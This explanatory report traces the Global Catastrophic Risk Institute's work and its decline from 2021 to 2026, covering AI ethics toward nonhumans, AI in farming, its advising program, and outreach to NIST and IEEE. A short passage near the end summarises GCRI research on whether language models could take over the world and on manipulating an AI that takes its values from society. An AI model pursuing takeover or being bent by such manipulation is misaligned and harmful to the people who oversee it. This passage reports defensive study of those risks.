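In the sustainability paper, Owe and Baum ask people who call for sustainable AI to specify what they want to sustain and why, for how long, and with how much effort. They reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability. Of these, 56 treated only humans as valuable for their own sake, 10 also treated nonhumans this way, and 16 were too ambiguous to classify. Only 8 indicated a time scale, and none specified how much effort to make.

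GCRI also distinguishes sustaining something from optimizing it. Imagine a village that lives on fish from a lake. If the villagers never catch more fish than the lake can replace, they can sustain their way of life forever, but they may always be poor. To optimize it, they would have to make their lives as good as possible over time, perhaps by building a school or finding better work than fishing. GCRI therefore treats sustainability as a minimum standard, a "not-terrible thing".

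Owe and Baum prefer optimization where the two goals conflict. They believe a life has the same value whenever it occurs, which makes the distant future very important because it could contain so many lives. For now, both goals mostly require keeping civilization intact. In roughly a billion years the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, and animals and plants will survive only if a technological civilization has taken them elsewhere. This connects concern for nonhumans with GCRI's main subject, global catastrophic risk.

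The goals diverge later, because a small settlement in space would be enough to sustain life from Earth, but optimization would mean expanding sooner and on a much larger scale to fill the universe with whatever has intrinsic value. That would require deciding what has intrinsic value, and Owe and Baum have not agreed on this. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on ethical principles that others may reject.

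### AI on farms

*Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), which Baum co-wrote, deals with a more immediate problem. According to GCRI, companies that apply AI and related technology to farming, forestry and aquaculture attracted $8.5 billion of investment from 2007 to 2020, most of it in farming.

Besides the dangers of bad data, corporate concentration and cyberattack, Galaz and colleagues describe a conflict between efficiency and resilience. A farm that uses AI to maximize the harvest of one crop may lose the variety of species that pollinate plants, control pests and keep the soil fertile. It will produce more in a normal year, but a drought or a new pest can do more damage. The savings from automation are also greatest on large farms, which gives owners a reason to create bigger and more uniform fields. Galaz and colleagues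 concede that AI's contribution will be hard to measure, because many other things also change how people use land.

They define sustainability by what the living world contributes to human development and prosperity, so they make a strong case for protecting ecosystems without assuming that ecosystems have intrinsic value. Owe and Baum's argument matters in practice mainly where human and nonhuman interests differ, as with a species whose extinction would hardly affect people.

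In 2022, Tzachor and colleagues proposed safeguards for the use of AI in farming. According to TABLE, a forum for debate about food systems, these include involving ecologists and rural anthropologists in designing the technology and testing it first in "digital sandboxes".

### Can ethics wait until strong AI exists?

When Baum invited questions on the EA Forum in December 2021, one reader doubted that AI ethics was worth doing yet. The reader expected people to build strong AI first and then decide what to do with it, and thought they would make better decisions with its help. The reader also thought the time after strong AI arrives matters far more than the time before.

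Baum replied that by then it could be too late. He accepted that people might be able to wait, for instance by using the new technology to secure a long period of reflection before making irreversible choices. But that is only one of many possible outcomes, and even then the result could depend on how they had set things up at the start. He added that ethics also matters for existing AI, including its environmental and military uses.

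Baum's answer is short, but its main point is sound. If the period after strong AI matters as much as the reader believes, a mistake in the initial design could be very harmful, which is a reason to start early. The objection is stronger against trying to settle every ethical question in advance. People who expect to have time for reflection might only need to make sure that they can still change course and that someone speaks for animals in the discussion.

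### A defense of human-centered ethics

The philosopher Fiorella Battaglia defends a kind of human-centered ethics in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), but rejects the idea that humans are superior or that only their interests count. In her view, humans belong at the center because they can control their actions in response to reasons and so can be responsible for what they do to others, which makes their central position a burden rather than a privilege.

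Battaglia criticizes Kant, who thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it corrupts the cruel person. She also criticizes the European approach to AI ethics, which rests on human rights and merely adds animals, the environment and future generations to a list. She wants to base responsibility on emotions such as guilt and resentment, partly because people can believe they ought to protect nature and still feel no motivation to do it.

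Battaglia's argument is compatible with most of what Owe and Baum say. She is mainly concerned with who has moral duties, and they are concerned with whose interests those duties should protect. Perhaps only humans can take responsibility for a river, but it doesn't follow that the river matters only because of humans. She does identify a gap in their case, since showing people they have been inconsistent may not make them care. But emotions are an uneven guide, because most people feel guilty more easily about a whale than about the insects in a field.

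### Animals and AI welfare since 2021

Other researchers have since written about AI and animals. Coghlan and Parker published a framework in 2023 for understanding how AI could harm animals' interests. Faunalytics' *Bringing Animals Into AI Ethics* summarizes another paper that, like Owe and Baum, criticizes AI ethics for largely ignoring animals. That paper also reviews four ethical issues the field had missed.

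The moral status of AI was already the exception in the 2021 survey, and philosophers now often study it alongside the moral status of animals. Jonathan Birch covered humans, other animals and AI in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. Jeff Sebo of New York University directs one center on animal protection and another on the nature and ethics of minds. In an interview with the Prindle Institute (2025), he described the moral status of animals and AI systems as a focus of his work.

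In *Does AI Deserve Our Protection?*, Sebo argues for caution if there is any chance that a being is sentient or otherwise morally significant. This addresses a problem Owe and Baum left open, which is how to act before knowing which nonhumans count. But "any chance" is a very low threshold. Sebo's examples of the nonhumans around us include plants and fungi as well as AI systems, and people can't be equally careful with all of them.

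Official language in Europe has changed less. Galaz and colleagues complained in 2021 that the draft of the European Union's AI Act mentioned environmental sustainability only in passing, as a possible voluntary requirement. Experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help companies comply with the Act, and one of the code's main aims is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The code is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A human-centric approach can still include concern for nonhumans. The European Commission's expert group took such an approach in its 2019 guidelines, which Owe and Baum counted among the few that valued nonhumans for their own sake.

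## Advising, policy outreach and the plans for 2022

GCRI's papers on corporate governance and on nonhumans recommend changes that mostly depend on other people, such as company managers, AI ethicists and the writers of standards. In 2021 GCRI's staff tried to reach these people directly by advising newcomers who might one day hold such jobs and by helping draft two guides to the management of AI.

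### From open call to joint project

The Advising and Collaboration Program begins each year with an open call. Anyone interested in global catastrophic risk can join by sending a short email. GCRI's staff then talk to as many respondents as they can, give them individual advice and introduce some of them to others in the field. People who suit a GCRI project may go on to work on it.

In GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), Baum counts 96 responses between May 12 and October 31. The staff spoke to 81 of the respondents, held 99 calls and made 44 introductions. Respondents ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals. Most lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, but others wrote from countries such as India, Argentina and Jordan.

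The open call listed nine projects. Thirty-nine people expressed interest in AI policy, 21 in a project on China and the United States, 16 in national security, 15 in nonhumans and AI ethics, and 13 in forecasting. The other four projects drew two to four people each. These numbers partly reflect who heard about the program. The organizations that circulated the call included 80,000 Hours, a careers service, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and both already had many followers interested in AI.

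Some of the conversations led to joint research. Four participants presented work with Baum at the 2021 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, which none of them had attended before. *December Newsletter* (Fitzgerald, 2021) lists their three posters. Uliana Certan's was about military AI. Manon Gouiran and Dakota Norris asked whether people would manage catastrophic risks better if they cared about a wider circle of beings. Aaron Martin studied why governments pay attention to asteroids, a subject that had interested only two of the 96 respondents.

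GCRI also started a fellowship in 2021 to recognize people who had done excellent work with it. Eight of the twelve fellows came from that year's advising program and two from earlier rounds. The program was therefore GCRI's main source of collaborators, although the staff who ran it also chose the fellows.

These figures show that GCRI answered most of the people who wrote to it and that a few then did research, but not whether anyone reduced a risk. That would require knowing what the participants would have done without GCRI and whether their work later changed an important decision. GCRI's *2021 Advising and Collaboration Program Testimonials* can't establish either, because they come from six participants, at least three of whom were also fellows.

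Later careers are just as hard to interpret. The staff page *our team* at CARMA, an organization that works on AI risk, lists a 2022 GCRI fellow who had also been deputy director of another institute in the field. But he also has more than ten years of experience in defense and intelligence, and might have found both jobs without the fellowship.

GCRI also published a post with advice that Baum often repeated to students and people early in their careers. One theme was that they should work across the divide between policy, social science and the humanities on one side and engineering and natural science on the other. Taking questions on the EA Forum that December, Baum told an undergraduate that newcomers should study, meet people and take opportunities as they come. Meeting people is often the hardest part, which helps explain why GCRI counts its introductions. Baum recommended fellowships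 but thought people should also create their own openings. He said anyone interested in AI policy should follow both current policy initiatives and the research, because people who can connect the two will stay in demand. He admitted that much of his advice would apply in any field.

### Two guides for organizations that use AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was developing an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Tony Barrett, GCRI's director of research, began outreach to NIST at the start of 2021 with money from Irlam. He wanted the framework to deal properly with catastrophic risks.

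The first months went well enough that Barrett received further funding. He continued the work from two other posts, at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit. GCRI also says Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute was instrumental. By the end of 2022, GCRI described itself as supporting an effort by several organizations that Barrett led from his Berkeley posts, so it can take more credit for starting the work than for what followed.

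In a Q&A on the EA Forum, Baum gave a reason for doing this work early. Governments were making their first serious AI policies, and he thought these might stay largely unchanged for a long time.

NIST published the first version of the framework in January 2023. It advises organizations to stop developing or using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Barrett had wanted a provision like this, but many other groups had commented on the drafts, so his influence on the wording is hard to establish.

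Baum and Owe joined an IEEE working group that was writing P2863, a recommended practice on how organizations should govern their AI. IEEE had authorized the project in February 2020 and originally described it as covering criteria such as safety, transparency, accountability and minimizing bias, along with steps for auditing, training and compliance. Baum and Owe pressed the group to address catastrophic risks and nonhumans as well.

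The work took more than six years. IEEE (2026) approved the document on June 4, 2026, as IEEE 2863-2026. It gives an organization's governing body principles, processes for carrying them out, and case studies that include conflicts between principles. IEEE's public abstract mentions neither catastrophic risk nor nonhumans, but it is only a few sentences long, so the omission is only weak evidence that Baum and Owe failed to persuade the group.

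### Staying out of party politics

GCRI also studied two problems that affect anyone who talks to governments about catastrophic risk. One is party politics. Differences between the parties' policies can affect the risks, which is a reason to comment on those policies. But governments expect outside analysts to be nonpartisan, and an organization that takes sides may lose the attention of half the people it needs to persuade.

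This became pressing on January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. GCRI condemned the attack in a public statement. GCRI's *January Newsletter* (2021) linked the attack to global catastrophic risk through visions of a worldwide genocide of nonwhite people, and through systems of disinformation that also make it harder to govern climate change and the pandemic.

After many private conversations with others in the field, GCRI concluded that it should remain nonpartisan but could discuss party politics if it did so thoughtfully and respectfully. It also noted that people of many political views had made important contributions to reducing catastrophic risk. This approach is sensible, but the attack on the Capitol was a fairly easy case because one can condemn political violence without opposing a party's program. The approach is less useful when one party supports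 a policy that would reduce a risk and the other opposes it.

### Whether to tell governments about AGI

The other problem was whether to discuss AGI with policymakers at all. Officials who understand the dangers might act to reduce them, but they might also conclude that AGI is a source of power and try to build it first, without adequate safety. Governments can do either because they both develop and regulate AI. GCRI's 2020 survey had found no sign of a military race for AGI, and careless outreach could have helped to start one.

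GCRI interviewed several knowledgeable people and found that the answer depended on their expectations about AGI and about how governments generally behave. Someone who expects AGI to come from a few companies, and trusts governments to regulate them, has a strong reason to speak up, while someone who expects a military competition has a reason to keep quiet. GCRI did not settle the question in 2021 and published nothing on it. Baum thought a similar debate among climate researchers could be instructive. They have long disagreed about whether even publishing on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, makes people less willing to cut emissions.

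Staying silent about a subject helps only while governments don't know about it. By 2024 GCRI was publishing research on whether large language models could take over the world.

### An assessment for donors

In December 2021, a long review of AI safety organizations, written for donors, included a short entry on GCRI. The reviewer described five of its papers, mostly in a sentence or two each, and called none of them excellent, though he or she used that word for papers from several other groups. The reviewer found the survey of AGI projects somewhat subjective in places but knew of nothing else like it since GCRI's first survey. The reviewer also discussed the statement on the Capitol attack and called its link to global genocide "a bit of a stretch".

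According to the review, GCRI spent $415,000 in 2021, planned to spend about $350,000 in 2022 and had about $600,000 in cash and pledges. That would last 1.7 years, longer than the roughly twelve months in GCRI's own report, perhaps because the review included pledges and used the lower spending planned for 2022.

The entry is of limited use for judging GCRI. The reviewer was interested in AI and covered work on other risks only briefly, although GCRI's main purpose is to work across many risks. The reviewer also warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with any organization in the review.

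### What became of the 2022 plans

GCRI expected to grow in 2022 while continuing in the same general direction. It left room to adjust to funding and new opportunities, but several of its plans were specific enough to check against its *2022 Annual Report* (2022).

| Plan for 2022 | What GCRI reported a year later |
|---|---|
| Continue research on AI, ethics and other topics | Nine publications, none mainly about AI |
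| Renew the work on AGI and policymakers | No result |
| Continue with the NIST and IEEE documents | Both continued into 2023 |
| Begin outreach on AI corporate governance | None |
| Probably do policy outreach on international security | Public commentary on Ukraine and nuclear war |
| Run the advising program again, possibly on a larger scale | 73 inquiries, 54 people spoken to, 22 introductions |
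| Plan the fellowship further in advance | Four fellows, down from twelve |
| Let the team settle before hiring | No hires, and Owe left at the end of the year |
| Raise money to continue and, if possible, expand | Budget down to about $350,000, with reserves until early 2024 |

Much of the change came from events GCRI could not have planned for. After Russia invaded Ukraine in late February, Baum turned to the risk of nuclear war, publishing analyses on social media, speaking to journalists and writing for BBC Future about how to estimate the risk. Extreme weather then drew attention to climate change, and in November the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. FTX's philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, and GCRI responded to the collapse with a statement on how organizations should judge the ethics of their donors.

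Baum concluded that very few people in the field were explaining the risks to the public, and that GCRI should probably do more of it. An organization that studies many risks should be able to change direction when one of them suddenly grows, and the war was a good reason to do so, but it is a less convincing reason for dropping corporate governance. Outreach on corporate governance was the most distinctive new item in the plans, and GCRI had just published two studies to support it. The 2022 report doesn't mention this outreach or explain what happened to the work on AGI and policymakers.

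Baum wrote that research in 2022 had "focused heavily on AI risk and related ethics issues", thanks to Irlam. The year's publications, however, cover natural disasters, places that kept COVID-19 out, nuclear war, climate change and the settlement of space. The closest to AI is the survey of the intrinsic value of nonhumans, which includes artificial ones. Journals are slow to publish, and some of the AI projects were still under way at the end of the year. GCRI had also planned to spend part of Irlam's donation on helping new people into the field. Still, none of the 2022 publications was mainly about AI, whereas all nine in 2021 were, although Irlam was paying for AI work in both years.

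The advising program's decline looks larger in the table than it was because 2021 was an exceptional year. GCRI reported 25% more inquiries in 2021 than in any earlier year, which puts the previous record at about 77. It also spoke to more than twice as many people as in any earlier year, so the previous record was at most 40. In 2022 it spoke to 54 people, more than in any year except 2021. Introductions, however, fell below their pre-2021 high of about 27.

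Baum had argued that GCRI's plans for 2022 deserved some confidence because it had kept to its plans for 2021. The outcome doesn't support him, since GCRI continued its existing activities, mostly on a smaller scale, and reported nothing from the two pieces of AI outreach that would have built most directly on its work in 2021.

### GCRI after 2022

GCRI had five team members at its peak in 2021 and 2022. De Neufville left at the end of 2021 and Owe a year later. *August 2023 Newsletter* (Baum, 2023) announced that Fitzgerald had left in January, so only the two founders remained. GCRI publicly acknowledged that its team now consisted only of white men from very similar backgrounds and said it was unhappy about this.

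A summary of GCRI's annual report for 2023 on the website liveforever.club mentions two papers. One proposed policies that would address many catastrophic risks at once. The other, on what public health workers could do about nuclear winter, came partly out of the fellowship. Baum wrote it with Andreas Vilhelmsson of Lund University, a fellow from 2022.

Five more publications followed in 2024. One, GCRI's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reported an anonymous survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists about where the virus came from. Two others were about AI. One warned that if an AI system takes its values from society as a whole, people can manipulate it much as they manipulate elections, for instance by suppressing votes or spreading disinformation. The other set out criteria for judging whether a language model could take over the world. It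 found that the models of the time fell short but recommended monitoring later ones.

Five publications in a year is more per staff member than GCRI produced in 2021, although outside collaborators did part of the work in both years and some of the research may have begun when the team was larger. The advising program declined further. In 2024 GCRI spoke to 23 people, made 16 introductions and named three fellows. It put out the call in September, four months later in the year than in 2021, which may explain some of the drop.

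Late in 2024 Barrett took a job at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The job required him to give up his post at GCRI, though he remained a senior advisor. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum wrote that he was now the only member of the core team and that he had considered closing the organization. He blamed a field that prefers to fund work on one risk at a time, but took full responsibility for GCRI's small size and said it could have done a lot differently. He decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent institute that compares the risks and notices when reducing one makes another worse.

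Baum gave no budget for 2024, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to money. Irlam was still paying for the advising program in 2023. In January 2026, GCRI still listed Baum as its only staff member, along with several outside advisors. It has since moved to a new website.
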